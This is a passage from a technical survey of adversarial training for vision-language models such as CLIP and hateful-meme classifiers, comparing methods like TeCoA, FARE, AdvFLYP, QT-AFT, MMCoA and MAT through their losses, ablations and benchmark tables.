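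A small change can determine whether a meme is hateful, as when "women" is replaced with "whisks" in the hateful caption "women belong in the kitchen". A typo in "kitchen" leaves the original caption hateful, but it may split the word into several unfamiliar pieces and so change the model's input more than the replacement does. A defence that makes the model ignore the typo could make it ignore the replacement as well. Contrastive learning offers some protection against this, because it pushes the two captions apart when they appear in the same batch. But if batches held 32 of FBHM's 8,500 training memes, a given pair would appear together only about 0.4% of the time.

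If this argument is right, the most harm should occur on FBHM, whose designers included confounders to test this kind of sensitivity. But the ensemble helped most there. UNITER may have been so poor at telling confounders apart that it had little sensitivity to lose. VILLA's perturbation ball may also have been too small to include a replaced word. In that case, VILLA would not have taught the model to ignore replaced words, but it would not have prepared the model for misread captions either. Testing the argument would require checking how often each model labels both members of a confounder pair correctly, before and after the defence.

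### When both losses train one network

In a network that learns from both losses, an update that reduces one can increase the other. Researchers check for this by computing the cosine similarity between the gradients of the two losses with respect to the model's weights. A negative value means the gradients conflict.

Waseda and colleagues measured the similarity between the gradients of a classification loss and an invariance loss, which pulls the embeddings of a clean image and its attacked copy together. The invariance loss resembles a contrastive loss without negatives. The similarity stayed near zero during training, and the gradients conflicted for more than 40% of the network's parameters. Moving the attacked embedding towards the clean one repairs it, but the invariance loss also moves the clean embedding towards the attacked one. They traced the conflict to this second movement,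 which damages a good representation.

Their remedy holds the clean embedding fixed, so that only the attacked one moves. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, this raised the gradient similarity from 0.06 to 0.68, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.5% to 45.2%. Accuracy rose, to 49.3%, only when they also gave clean and attacked images separate normalisation layers. Removing a gradient conflict therefore doesn't always improve the model.

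Negatives can add another conflict, which Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022) call identity confusion in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*. If an attack moves a dog picture's embedding close to that of a cat, the contrastive loss pulls the clean dog towards its attacked copy and pushes it away from the cat, although the attacked copy and the cat are now in almost the same place. Yu and colleagues reduce the problem by making the clean embedding move less than the attacked one, and by pushing the attacked copy away from nearby negatives more strongly. Both changes improved on existing methods. *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training* (2023) describes a related problem, class confusion, in which the push from a negative moves a clean example towards the wrong class.

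Even without attacks, contrastive losses conflict with other objectives at widely varying rates. In *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026), a contrastive loss conflicted with an image-reconstruction loss in 86.3% of training steps, and the conflict grew as training went on. In *MTV* (2026), a vision-language loss and a self-supervised image loss conflicted in only 21.4% of batches, and training on all the objectives together worked better than adding them one at a time. By contrast, the meme detector RA-HMD did worse when it learned from all its losses at once.

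## White-box tests of CLIP trained with a contrastive adversarial loss

The meme ensemble trained its two defences in separate networks. With CLIP, developers can combine both in one objective, because CLIP already learns from a contrastive loss between images and texts. An attack changes the pixels to raise that loss, and training changes the image encoder to lower it. Several such methods have improved CLIP's robustness, but ablations, which change one part of a method at a time, suggest that the contrastive form of the loss adds little by itself. Most of the improvement over the earliest method comes from giving each training image its own description and from keeping the encoder close to the original CLIP.

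### TeCoA's loss and one training step

Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA in 2022, and most later methods build on it. It needs labelled photographs, usually from ImageNet. For an attacked image x′ with the correct class y, the loss is:

L(x′, y) = −log [ exp(sim(f(x′), g(c_y))/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(f(x′), g(cₖ))/τ) ]

Here f is the image encoder, g is the text encoder, and cₖ is the name of class k in a template such as "This is a photo of a dog". As in SimCLR, sim is cosine similarity and τ is the temperature. Training changes only the image encoder's weights, θ. The text encoder stays frozen, so the embeddings of the class names never change. One training step runs as follows:

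1. The program takes a batch of photographs and looks up the embeddings of all the class names.
2. PGD alters each photograph to raise its loss. The original recipe used two steps and a budget of 1/255.
3. The image encoder processes the altered photographs, and the program computes the loss again.
4. Backpropagation shows how to change the image encoder to lower this loss, and the program updates the weights.

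The photograph of a dog from the earlier example has similarities of 0.29 to "dog", 0.25 to "cat" and 0.21 to "horse", which give a loss of 0.02 at a temperature of 0.01. If the attack changes the similarities to 0.22, 0.27 and 0.21, the probability of "dog" falls to 0.7% and the loss rises to 5.0. The update then moves the attacked photograph's embedding towards "dog" and away from "cat". It hardly pushes the embedding away from "horse", because "horse" has a very low probability.

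Researchers disagree about whether TeCoA's loss is contrastive. Waseda and colleagues call it contrastive because it pulls an image towards one text and pushes it away from others. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat it as ordinary classification. In TeCoA, the negatives are always the same list of class names, all photographs of a class share one text, and the loss for an image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

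### Tying the encoder to the original CLIP

Fine-tuning on ImageNet makes CLIP lose some of what it learned from 400 million captions. In tests by Xing and colleagues, TeCoA lowered average clean accuracy on 14 other datasets from 62.0% to 51.4%. Several methods limit this drop by comparing the encoder with f₀, a frozen copy of the original.

FARE, the method from *Robust CLIP*, relies on this comparison alone:

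min over θ of E [ max over x′ within ε of x of ‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖² ]

In FARE, the attack moves the image's embedding away from the one the original CLIP gave the clean image, and training moves it back. FARE needs no labels or text, and it isn't contrastive because it has no negatives. The encoder can't lower the loss by giving every image the same embedding, because the frozen targets differ from image to image.

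PMG-AFT keeps TeCoA's loss and adds two KL divergences, which resemble VILLA's consistency term. One compares the model's prediction on the attacked image with the original CLIP's prediction on that image. The other compares the model's predictions on the attacked and clean images.

Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting*, use the original CLIP's prediction on the clean image as the target instead. Their loss has three terms:

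L(x′, y) + 2 · (1 − p) · KL(attacked prediction ‖ original clean prediction) + ‖f(x′) − f₀(x′)‖

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class of an attacked image. An image with p = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.8 in the second term, while one with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on the images the attack affects most. The third term keeps the embeddings of attacked images close to the original encoder's.

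With TeCoA's loss alone, Naghavian and Tavassolipour's model averaged 45.6% on clean images and 30.4% under PGD with 100 steps (PGD-100). Adding the weighted KL term raised these to 51.5% and 33.6%, and adding the embedding term raised them to 53.7% and 34.9%. Tying the model to the original CLIP thus helped clean accuracy more than robustness. They don't report a version with an unweighted KL term, so it's unclear from their ablation whether the weighting matters.

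### Richer text

A photograph labelled "dog" may also show a red collar, a pond and some ducks. QT-AFT, the method of Waseda and colleagues, replaces the label with a caption of about 50 words, written by a vision-language model. Its loss adds a caption term to FARE's:

‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖² − 10 · log [ exp(sim(f(x′), g(t))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(f(x′), g(tⱼ))/τ) ]

Here t is the image's own caption, and the sum runs over all 128 captions in the batch. This term is contrastive in the strict sense because it uses the other images' captions as negatives. The attack raises the combined loss, which training then lowers.

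*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAFT, which uses descriptions of classes instead of individual images. In SAFT-L, a language model writes descriptions of what a dog, for example, looks like, and the program keeps the five whose embeddings are closest to that of the word "dog". This filter is meant to remove invented details, such as wings. The attack then lowers the image's average similarity to the five descriptions. SAFT-M uses a model that also takes example photographs of the class as input.

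Zhang and colleagues developed SAFT after finding that attacks on one template don't always reduce an image's similarity to other descriptions. They attacked photographs of six kinds of animal. Every attack lowered the similarity to the template, but only 64.8% lowered the similarity to a set of descriptions written by a language model, and 28.6% lowered a third measure, which compares parts of the image with such descriptions.

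A model trained on one template doesn't necessarily depend on its wording. TGA-ZSR, an earlier method that combines TeCoA's loss with one on the model's attention, trains with a single template. It averaged 46.8% robust accuracy on three datasets with that template and between 43.6% and 46.8% with 12 unfamiliar ones. SAFT-L's advantage over it was about the same with familiar and new wording, at 6.4 points on the training template and 4.8 to 7.0 points on the others.

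### CLIP's own loss on attacked images

AdvFLYP, the method of Xing and colleagues, continues CLIP's pretraining with attacked images. Its training data are a million image-text pairs drawn at random from LAION-400M, a public collection from the web. For a batch of N pairs, with sᵢⱼ for the similarity between attacked image i and text j, the loss is:

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

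The first half of the contrastive loss measures how well the model picks the right text for each image. The second half measures how well it picks the right image for each text, so an attack on one image can raise the loss of another pair. Suppose the caption of a dog photograph has a similarity of 0.24 to that photograph and 0.23 to a cat photograph. At a temperature of 0.01, the caption's loss is 0.31. If the attack raises the cat photograph's similarity to the caption to 0.26, the caption's loss rises to 2.13, although the dog photograph hasn't changed. The program therefore has to search for perturbations to all the images in the batch together.

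Web captions are often inaccurate, and attacks against them can badly distort the image embeddings. A regularised version of AdvFLYP therefore adds PMG-AFT's two KL terms and two similar terms for embeddings. The embedding terms keep an attacked image's embedding close to the original CLIP's embedding of the same attacked image and to the model's own embedding of the clean image.

Delta-CLIP's image encoder is trained on attacked images from the start. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the model on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion web images, using an equal mix of original and synthetic captions. They first trained the text encoder on clean data and then froze it. To save computation, they began with small images and two PGD steps, then moved to larger images with three and later four steps. They also added a second loss that trains the model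 to write captions.

### Average results

The studies differ in their encoders, test datasets and attacks, so the table sorts their results into five groups. Figures are comparable only within a group. In groups A to D, the perturbation budget for each model was the same in testing as in training.

- **Group A** comes from Xing and colleagues, who tested a small encoder, ViT-B/32, on 14 datasets.
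- **Group B** comes from Waseda and colleagues, who tested ViT-B/16, which divides images into finer patches, on 16 datasets. They used the two PGD versions from AutoAttack on 1,000 images per dataset.
- **Group C** comes from Naghavian and Tavassolipour, who tested ViT-B/32. They included the training dataset in their averages, and the figures here leave it out, which makes 14 datasets.
- **Group D** comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested ViT-B/32 on group C's 14 datasets and ImageNet.
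- **Group E** comes from Wang and colleagues. The figures are averages over five variants of ImageNet, such as sketches and unusual camera angles. TeCoA and FARE use the ViT-L/14 encoder here, while Delta-CLIP uses the larger ViT-H/14.

| Group | Method | Training data | Attack and budget | Clean accuracy, % | Robust accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Undefended CLIP | None added | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 62.0 | 0.1 |
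| A | FARE | ImageNet | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 59.5 | 21.0 |
| A | TeCoA | ImageNet | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 51.4 | 32.2 |
| A | PMG-AFT | ImageNet | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 54.3 | 33.9 |
| A | AdvFLYP | 1 million web pairs | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 54.3 | 34.9 |
| A | AdvFLYP, regularised | 1 million web pairs | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 55.8 | 37.7 |
| B | TeCoA | ImageNet | AutoAttack (part), 4/255 | 43.3 | 21.8 |
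| B | FARE | ImageNet | AutoAttack (part), 4/255 | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| B | QT-AFT | ImageNet with captions | AutoAttack (part), 4/255 | 51.6 | 25.8 |
| C | TeCoA | Tiny-ImageNet | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 42.7 | 26.7 |
| C | PMG-AFT | Tiny-ImageNet | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 45.9 | 30.6 |
| C | Confidence-Aware Weighting | Tiny-ImageNet | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 52.2 | 32.3 |
| D | TeCoA | Tiny-ImageNet | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 43.1 | 23.6 |
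| D | PMG-AFT | Tiny-ImageNet | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 37.4 | 26.7 |
| D | TGA-ZSR | Tiny-ImageNet | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 54.6 | 28.9 |
| D | SAFT-L | Tiny-ImageNet | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 55.3 | 30.1 |
| E | TeCoA | ImageNet | White-box, 4/255 | 50.4 | 24.6 |
| E | FARE | ImageNet | White-box, 4/255 | 53.3 | 21.4 |
| E | Delta-CLIP | DataComp-1B | White-box, 4/255 | 67.1 | 50.6 |

Groups C and D show why comparisons across groups are unsafe. Both give results for PMG-AFT with the same encoder, training data and budget. On the 14 datasets they share, PMG-AFT's robust accuracy is 30.6% in group C and 27.2% in group D, and its clean accuracy is 45.9% and 38.4%. These gaps are larger than the 1.7 and 1.2 points of robust accuracy that the two studies' own methods gain over the next best. Naghavian and Tavassolipour also took their baseline figures from the paper that introduced TGA-ZSR rather than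 training the competing models under their own conditions.

FARE's rank depends heavily on the set-up. It is 11 points less robust than TeCoA in group A but slightly more robust in group B. This may be partly because group A trained with two attack steps and group B with ten. At the start of fine-tuning, the encoder is identical to the original CLIP, so FARE's loss and its gradient are both zero on an unaltered image. PGD therefore needs a random start to get a nonzero gradient, and two steps are few for finding a strong attack from there.

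Delta-CLIP's lead in group E is by far the largest. It is twice as robust as TeCoA and also much more accurate on clean images. But it differs from the other two in model size, image resolution, training data and the added captioning loss, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the contrastive loss. It does suggest that CLIP isn't limited to the low scores of fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues note that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training, which already requires a lot of computation at this scale.

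### Loss, text or regulariser?

Xing and colleagues report results for enough variants of their method to separate the effects of its parts. All the models in the next table use the same encoder. Robust accuracy is averaged over 14 datasets under AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Training images | Text | Loss | Regulariser | Robust accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Class names | TeCoA | None | 32.17 |
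| ImageNet | Class names | Contrastive | None | 31.23 |
| Web | Captions | Contrastive | None | 34.94 |
| ImageNet | Class names | TeCoA | Predictions | 33.89 |
| ImageNet | Class names | Contrastive | Predictions | 33.33 |
| Web | Captions | Contrastive | Predictions | 37.40 |
| ImageNet | Class names | TeCoA | Predictions and embeddings | 33.88 |
| ImageNet | Captions | Contrastive | Predictions and embeddings | 36.93 |
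| Web | Captions | Contrastive | Predictions and embeddings | 37.74 |

Changing only the loss didn't help. With ImageNet's class names as the text, CLIP's contrastive loss gave 31.23% robust accuracy, compared with 32.17% for TeCoA's loss. The contrastive loss was also slightly worse with the prediction regulariser. Without a regulariser, clean accuracy was almost the same, at 51.7% for the contrastive loss and 51.4% for TeCoA's.

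This test may be a little unfair to the contrastive loss. In a random batch of 256 photographs from 1,000 equally common classes, more than a fifth share their class with another photograph in the batch. For these photographs, the loss treats a text identical to the correct one as a negative. Xing and colleagues did not correct for this. A version that left out the duplicates might have matched TeCoA or beaten it slightly.

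Replacing class names with captions made a much larger difference. Training with the contrastive loss and both regularisers on ImageNet photographs captioned by Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, gave 36.93%, compared with 33.88% for TeCoA with the same regularisers and class names. Switching to web images and their captions added only 0.81 points. Xing and colleagues' method therefore had about four-fifths of its lead over TeCoA with both regularisers before the switch to web data, although they stress the importance of training on data like CLIP's own.

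The regularisers account for most of the rest. The prediction terms added 1.7 points of robustness to TeCoA and 2.5 to AdvFLYP, but lowered AdvFLYP's clean accuracy by 0.4 points. The embedding terms barely changed AdvFLYP's robustness but raised its clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5%. With TeCoA, they added only about a point to each measure. Xing and colleagues suggest that attacks on noisy web pairs distort embeddings more than attacks on class labels do, so there is more for the embedding terms to correct.

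Attacks turned the embeddings of 256 ImageNet photographs by an average of about 34° for the original CLIP, 7° for AdvFLYP and 6° for the regularised version. Most of the stability therefore came from training on attacked images.

QT-AFT's experiments point the same way, with a different encoder and a larger budget. Waseda and colleagues first compared the attacks that different training objectives produce. They attacked 10,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how similar each attacked image remained to its clean version, its class name and its caption:

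| What the attack tries to do | Clean image | Class name | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| Change the predicted class (TeCoA) | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| Move away from the clean image (FARE) | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| Break the match with the caption | 0.576 | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| FARE's aim and TeCoA's together | 0.404 | 0.099 | 0.155 |
| FARE's aim and the caption's together (QT-AFT) | 0.370 | 0.171 | 0.091 |

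An image keeps about two-thirds of its similarity to its caption after an attack on the class, and about 70% of its similarity to the class name after an attack on the caption. Training the encoder against one attack therefore only partly trains it against the other. Captions mention many objects and properties besides the labelled object, so an encoder that learns to resist attacks on captions may do better on unfamiliar classes.

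The accuracy figures support this, though similarities alone can't establish it. FARE's loss alone gave a robust accuracy of 22.4%. Adding TeCoA's class-name term raised it to 23.3%, and adding the caption term instead raised it to 25.8%. Clean accuracy was also higher with captions (51.6%) than with class names (49.7%). The two terms differ in the form of the loss as well as the text, but the ablations of AdvFLYP suggest that the form contributes little. Waseda and colleagues didn't report the accuracy of a model trained on the caption term alone, so it isn't known how much that term depends on FARE's.

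It is less clear which features of the captions matter. Waseda and colleagues found that removing adjectives and adverbs lowered robust accuracy from 25.8% to 24.3%, and concluded that these words help. But keeping only the nouns, which also removes adjectives and adverbs, gave 25.6%. If those words added 1.5 points, the nouns-only version should have lost at least that much. Differences of about a point may come from chance variation between training runs, which the study didn't measure. The advantage of captions over class names is more secure. It held when a smaller model wrote the captions (24.7%), when another model wrote them (25.5%), and for every weight the researchers tried for the caption term (24.4% to 25.8%).

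The caption term may also improve only classification. LLaVA and a similar model, OpenFlamingo, use CLIP as their image encoder. When Waseda and colleagues replaced it with hardened versions, FARE's encoder was slightly more robust than QT-AFT's in six of eight tests of captioning and question answering under attack.

SAFT provides weaker evidence for richer text, because its results vary erratically with the number of descriptions per class. On Tiny-ImageNet and three other datasets, average robust accuracy under PGD-100 was 45.4% with four descriptions, 53.2% with five and 48.6% with six. TGA-ZSR, whose loss SAFT uses, scored 47.1% with its single template. SAFT scored lower than TGA-ZSR with five of the ten numbers of descriptions tried. Zhang and colleagues chose five descriptions because it gave the best result on these same test datasets, so SAFT's scores on them are probably optimistic.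 A single description gave 50.3%, about half the gain from five, so averaging many descriptions isn't essential.

Larger batches usually help ordinary contrastive learning because they supply more negatives. Xing and colleagues found that AdvFLYP did badly with batches smaller than 256, but that batches of 512 and 1,024 lowered robustness while improving clean accuracy. They suggest that PGD finds weaker attacks when it has to optimise the perturbations of more images together.

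The contrastive loss adds no robustness when the text stays the same, but it still lets the model learn from captions, which are more informative than class labels. TeCoA compares each image with a fixed list of classes, which isn't practical when a million images each have their own caption. A contrastive loss uses only the other captions in the batch as negatives. None of these experiments tests whether the negatives are necessary. That would require training on captions with a loss that only pulls each attacked image towards its own caption, perhaps with FARE's term to prevent collapse.

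The amount of training data also matters. Regularised AdvFLYP's robust accuracy was 37.7% with a million web pairs but 31.8% with 100,000, slightly below that of plain TeCoA trained on all of ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues trained TeCoA on both Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 small images, and ImageNet. The larger dataset raised its average robust accuracy under PGD-100 from 26.0% to 31.3% and its clean accuracy from 43.1% to 53.6%. The number of passes through the data also differed, and the two averages cover slightly different datasets, but the increase is larger than most gains reported for new losses.

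The kind of fine-tuning data affects clean accuracy even without attacks. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 clean, labelled ImageNet photographs, its average clean accuracy on the 14 datasets fell from 62.0% to 60.5%. After fine-tuning on 100,000 clean web pairs, it was 62.1%. So a small part of TeCoA's loss in clean accuracy comes from fine-tuning on labelled photographs rather than from the attacks.

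Freezing the text encoder also helped. When Xing and colleagues trained it together with the image encoder, regularised AdvFLYP's robust accuracy fell from 37.7% to 33.9% and its clean accuracy from 55.8% to 53.8%. The attacks alter only the images, so there is little reason to change the text embeddings, and doing so may damage what CLIP learned in pretraining.

### Which gains survive AutoAttack

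The methods differ in how well their gains hold up when AutoAttack replaces PGD:

| Method and the baseline it is compared with | Lead under PGD, points | Lead under AutoAttack, points |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised AdvFLYP over PMG-AFT | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Confidence-Aware Weighting over PMG-AFT | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| QT-AFT over FARE | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| SAFT-L over TGA-ZSR | 3.9 | 1.2 |

The leads of AdvFLYP and Confidence-Aware Weighting are slightly larger under AutoAttack than under PGD. QT-AFT's lead is about a quarter smaller, although its PGD test used the full datasets and its AutoAttack test used only 1,000 images from each. Under AutoAttack, QT-AFT led its most robust competitor, PMG-AFT, by 2.2 points. Its lead over PMG-AFT was only 0.6 points under the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which tries to make a wrong class score higher than the right one.

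QT-AFT's lead also depends on encoder size. With ViT-L/14, it averaged 24.7% under AutoAttack, behind FARE at 25.5% and TeCoA at 25.0%. Without one medical dataset, QT-AFT would have led FARE by 0.8 points. It kept its lead in clean accuracy, with 57.2% to FARE's 54.5%.

SAFT's gain shrinks most, leaving a lead of 1.2 points under AutoAttack. That is barely larger than the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues trained SAFT three times, and its average accuracy under PGD-100 had a standard deviation of 1.0 point. They also report a lead of 7.5 points under the CW attack, where SAFT-L kept 37.5% accuracy. But AutoAttack reduced the same model to 30.1% at the same budget, so CW must have failed to find some adversarial examples that exist, and much of the lead under CW must come from that failure.

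TGA-ZSR is the most extreme case. When Xing and colleagues trained it on ImageNet, its robust accuracy was 37.9% under PGD, the best of the existing methods they tested, but 0.07% under AutoAttack, about the same as undefended CLIP. Waseda and colleagues also trained it on ImageNet and, at 4/255, measured 15.8% under PGD but only 0.2% under CW. These drops fit the vanishing-gradient problem that Croce and Hein described. The training set-up must also matter, because TGA-ZSR kept 28.9% under AutoAttack when Zhang and colleagues trained it on Tiny-ImageNet, the dataset its developers designed it for.

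This makes SAFT's ImageNet results hard to interpret, since SAFT uses TGA-ZSR's loss and Zhang and colleagues tested the ImageNet versions only with PGD-100. Under that attack, SAFT-L kept 30.8% accuracy and SAFT-M 31.7%, both below PMG-AFT's 32.8%. Their clean accuracy was more than eight points higher, which would be a good trade if the robustness is real. Testing the same models with AutoAttack would settle whether it is.

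## Tests that alter the text, or image and text together

The attacks on CLIP in the previous section changed only pixels. Someone who posts a captioned picture can often change the words too, and attacking both can do much more damage than attacking one. Evtimov and colleagues tested six classifiers trained on Hateful Memes. When they attacked image and text together, the worst-affected classifier misclassified 73% of the memes it had previously classified correctly. Image attacks alone averaged 45%, and character edits alone averaged 30%.

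These figures come from attackers with different knowledge. The 45% applies to attackers who have the system's object detector. The 30% is the top of the range for two text attacks, one that uses the model itself and one that scrambles the caption until it is unreadable. The 73% applies to attackers who have only the training data and practise on a substitute model. These attackers flipped 44% of correct answers on average with image attacks alone, and 16 to 19% with readable character edits.

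### Why two attacks can do more than one

Attacking image and text together can change a meme's classification when neither attack would do so alone. Suppose a detector adds an image score and a text score, and classifies a meme as hateful if the total is above zero. A hateful meme has a total of 1.0. An image attack lowers it by 0.7, and character edits to the text lower it by 0.5. Either attack alone leaves the total positive, but together they bring it to −0.2.

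If the two attacks flipped memes independently, rates of 44% and 18% would combine to about 54%. ConcatBERT, the classifier with the 73% rate, concatenates an image embedding and a text embedding and passes the result to a small network. It did not stand out under single attacks, so partial damage of this kind probably explains much of the difference.

The attacks were also strong, and the classifiers were weak. The image perturbation budget was 0.1, or about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. ConcatBERT's clean accuracy was only 58.8%, so many of its correct answers may have had thin margins. The joint attack reduced its accuracy to about 16%.

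Evtimov and colleagues computed each image attack with the text unchanged, then paired it with a separately made text attack. Tests on CLIP show that image and text attacks made separately can interfere with each other.

### MMCoA: attacked inputs matched with clean ones

Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, introduced MMCoA, which trains both of CLIP's encoders. For an image x with the text t ("This is a photo of a dog") and attacked versions x′ and t′, it uses two contrastive losses:

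image loss = −log [ exp(sim(f(x′), g(t))/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(f(x′), g(tₖ))/τ) ]

text loss = −log [ exp(sim(f(x), g(t′))/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(f(x), g(t′ₖ))/τ) ]

The image loss has the same form as TeCoA's and pulls the attacked image towards its clean text. The text loss pulls the attacked text towards its clean image. Each has a weight of 0.5.

PGD perturbs the images with a budget of 1/255. BERT-Attack alters the text by replacing one token (a word or part of a word). It uses a language model to propose replacements and keeps the one that moves the text embedding furthest. The replaced token is usually in the class name, because the rest of the template has little effect on the embedding.

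The table shows the percentage accuracy of models trained and tested on the same dataset. For the joint attack, Zhou and colleagues combined the image and text attacks.

| Dataset and number of classes | Model | Clean | Image attack | Text attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | Undefended CLIP | 88.6 | 9.3 | 79.7 | 11.7 |
| | TeCoA | 95.9 | 85.1 | 92.0 | 79.5 |
| | MMCoA | 96.2 | 84.6 | 96.2 | 84.5 |
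| CIFAR-100 (100) | Undefended CLIP | 62.3 | 4.6 | 37.2 | 2.4 |
| | TeCoA | 80.0 | 60.7 | 57.0 | 44.3 |
| | MMCoA | 81.5 | 59.5 | 75.4 | 55.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200) | Undefended CLIP | 59.5 | 1.9 | 19.7 | 2.2 |
| | TeCoA | 66.3 | 49.0 | 25.1 | 19.8 |
| | MMCoA | 76.1 | 54.0 | 54.1 | 39.2 |
| ImageNet (1,000) | Undefended CLIP | 59.2 | 0.8 | 13.7 | 1.8 |
| | TeCoA | 63.3 | 41.5 | 15.8 | 12.0 |
| | MMCoA | 67.8 | 46.6 | 41.3 | 30.0 |

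Undefended CLIP did slightly better under the joint attack than under the image attack alone on three of the four datasets. PGD had computed the pixel changes against the original text, so replacing the text probably undid some of their effect. An attacker who optimised both changes together could do at least as well as with the image attack, because they could leave the text unchanged. These joint results are therefore upper limits on the models' true robustness.

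MMCoA's advantage over TeCoA is clear on familiar data, especially with many classes. It shrinks under other conditions:

- **A better-coordinated attack.** Co-Attack computes the image perturbation with the attacked text in view. On Tiny-ImageNet it cut MMCoA's accuracy to 22.9% and TeCoA's to 17.9%, reducing the lead from 19 points to five. On CIFAR-100, though, MMCoA still led by 12 points.
- **Unfamiliar datasets.** After training on ImageNet, MMCoA averaged 21.9% on 14 other datasets under the original joint attack, and TeCoA averaged 20.5%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no method they tested significantly improved CLIP's resistance to text attacks on unfamiliar datasets.

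They also trained with each loss alone. On ImageNet, the text loss alone gave 50.8% accuracy under text attack but only 3.1% under image attack. Adding the image loss lowered accuracy under text attack to 41.3%.

The text loss seems to help less against image attacks than the results of the same experiment suggest. Accuracy under image attack was 32.6% with the image loss alone and 46.6% with both losses. But TeCoA, which uses a loss of the same form as the image loss, reached 41.5%. Zhou and colleagues tuned TeCoA's learning rate and training time, but may not have tuned the version with only the image loss.

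The text attack is a less realistic threat than the image attack, because an attacker would need access to the operator's list of class names. Replacing a class name may also change its meaning. If "dog" becomes "wolf", a photograph of a dog should no longer match the text, but MMCoA's text loss trains the model to match them. *Robustness in Both Domains* cites an earlier study in which 56.5% of word-level attacks changed the meaning of the sentence.

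### MAT: attacked pairs and extra captions

In *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships*, Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen (2024) successfully train a model by matching attacked images with attacked texts. Zhou and colleagues rejected this approach on the grounds that it gives the model no useful guidance. The Waseda method, MAT, first replaces one token of a caption to lower its similarity to the image. It then runs two steps of PGD on the image, with a budget of 2/255, to lower the similarity further. Finally, it updates both encoders with CLIP's contrastive loss on the attacked pairs.

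MAT's main task is retrieval rather than classification. The model has to find a photograph's caption among many others, or find the photograph that matches a caption. Text attacks are more realistic in retrieval, because people who upload captioned pictures may want to change how those pictures rank in search results. The next table shows how often CLIP ranked a correct caption first on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. SGA is a stronger attack related to Co-Attack that uses sets of matching images and captions instead of single pairs.

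| Training | Clean | Image attack | Text attack | Joint: Co-Attack | Joint: SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.1 | 11.9 | 75.4 | 11.0 | 0.6 |
| FARE | 75.9 | 69.7 | 53.2 | 41.8 | 27.1 |
| TeCoA, adapted to retrieval | 83.1 | 77.7 | 64.7 | 52.9 | 27.5 |
| MAT | 83.7 | 77.4 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 37.5 |
| MAT with four extra captions per image | 85.7 | 82.0 | 77.6 | 63.3 | 45.6 |

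MAT matched TeCoA under image attack and did better whenever the text changed. The image attack lowered MAT's score by 6.3 points and the text attack by 11.5, a total of 17.8, but the joint attacks did far more damage. Co-Attack lowered the score by 26.8 points and SGA by 46.2.

Random caption edits gave about three-quarters of the gain from BERT-Attack, which looks for the most damaging word replacements, and took much less computation. With ten PGD steps on the image, training on unaltered captions (the adapted TeCoA) scored 27.5% under SGA. Random swaps, deletions, synonyms and similar word edits raised this to 36.0%, and BERT-Attack raised it to 38.5%.

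Flickr30k has five human captions for each photograph, but MAT normally uses only one. Adding the other four raised its score under SGA by 8.1 points. On COCO, a larger dataset, the same change raised the score by 3.6 points, from 17.7% to 21.3%. Captions written by InternVL helped less, adding 2.8 points on Flickr30k and 1.2 on COCO. Waseda and colleagues had asked InternVL to describe only the background or the style in some captions, and these matched the photographs less closely.

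The extra captions could help because they show the model that one image has many valid descriptions, or simply because they are more data. A controlled experiment on COCO separates the two explanations, although it added altered images as well as captions. Starting from 30,000 pairs, Waseda and colleagues added 60,000 altered images and as many extra captions, and measured recall under SGA in both directions of search:

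| Training data | First direction, % | Second direction, % |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 original pairs | 10.8 | 7.3 |
| Additions paired only with each other | 15.5 | 10.6 |
| Additions paired with the originals (one-to-many) | 16.3 | 11.4 |
| 90,000 original pairs | 16.1 | 11.8 |

Adding the data in any form produced at least four-fifths of the gain. Linking each original to several partners added 0.8 points in each direction. The added data still helped about as much as 60,000 new captioned photographs.

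Training against text attacks isn't always worthwhile. Waseda and colleagues tested BLIP, another vision-language model, on writing captions, where only the image could be attacked. FARE did slightly better than MAT trained with one caption per image, but worse than MAT trained with the extra human captions.

### LEAF: a hardened text encoder

LEAF, the method in *Robustness in Both Domains*, trains the text encoder separately. It applies FARE's idea to text, with g₀ as a frozen copy of the original text encoder:

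min over θ of E [ max over t′ within k edits of t of ‖g(t′) − g₀(t)‖² ]

LEAF trains on text with one character inserted, deleted or replaced (k = 1). Its loss uses no negative examples or images, so LEAF is adversarial training without a contrastive loss.

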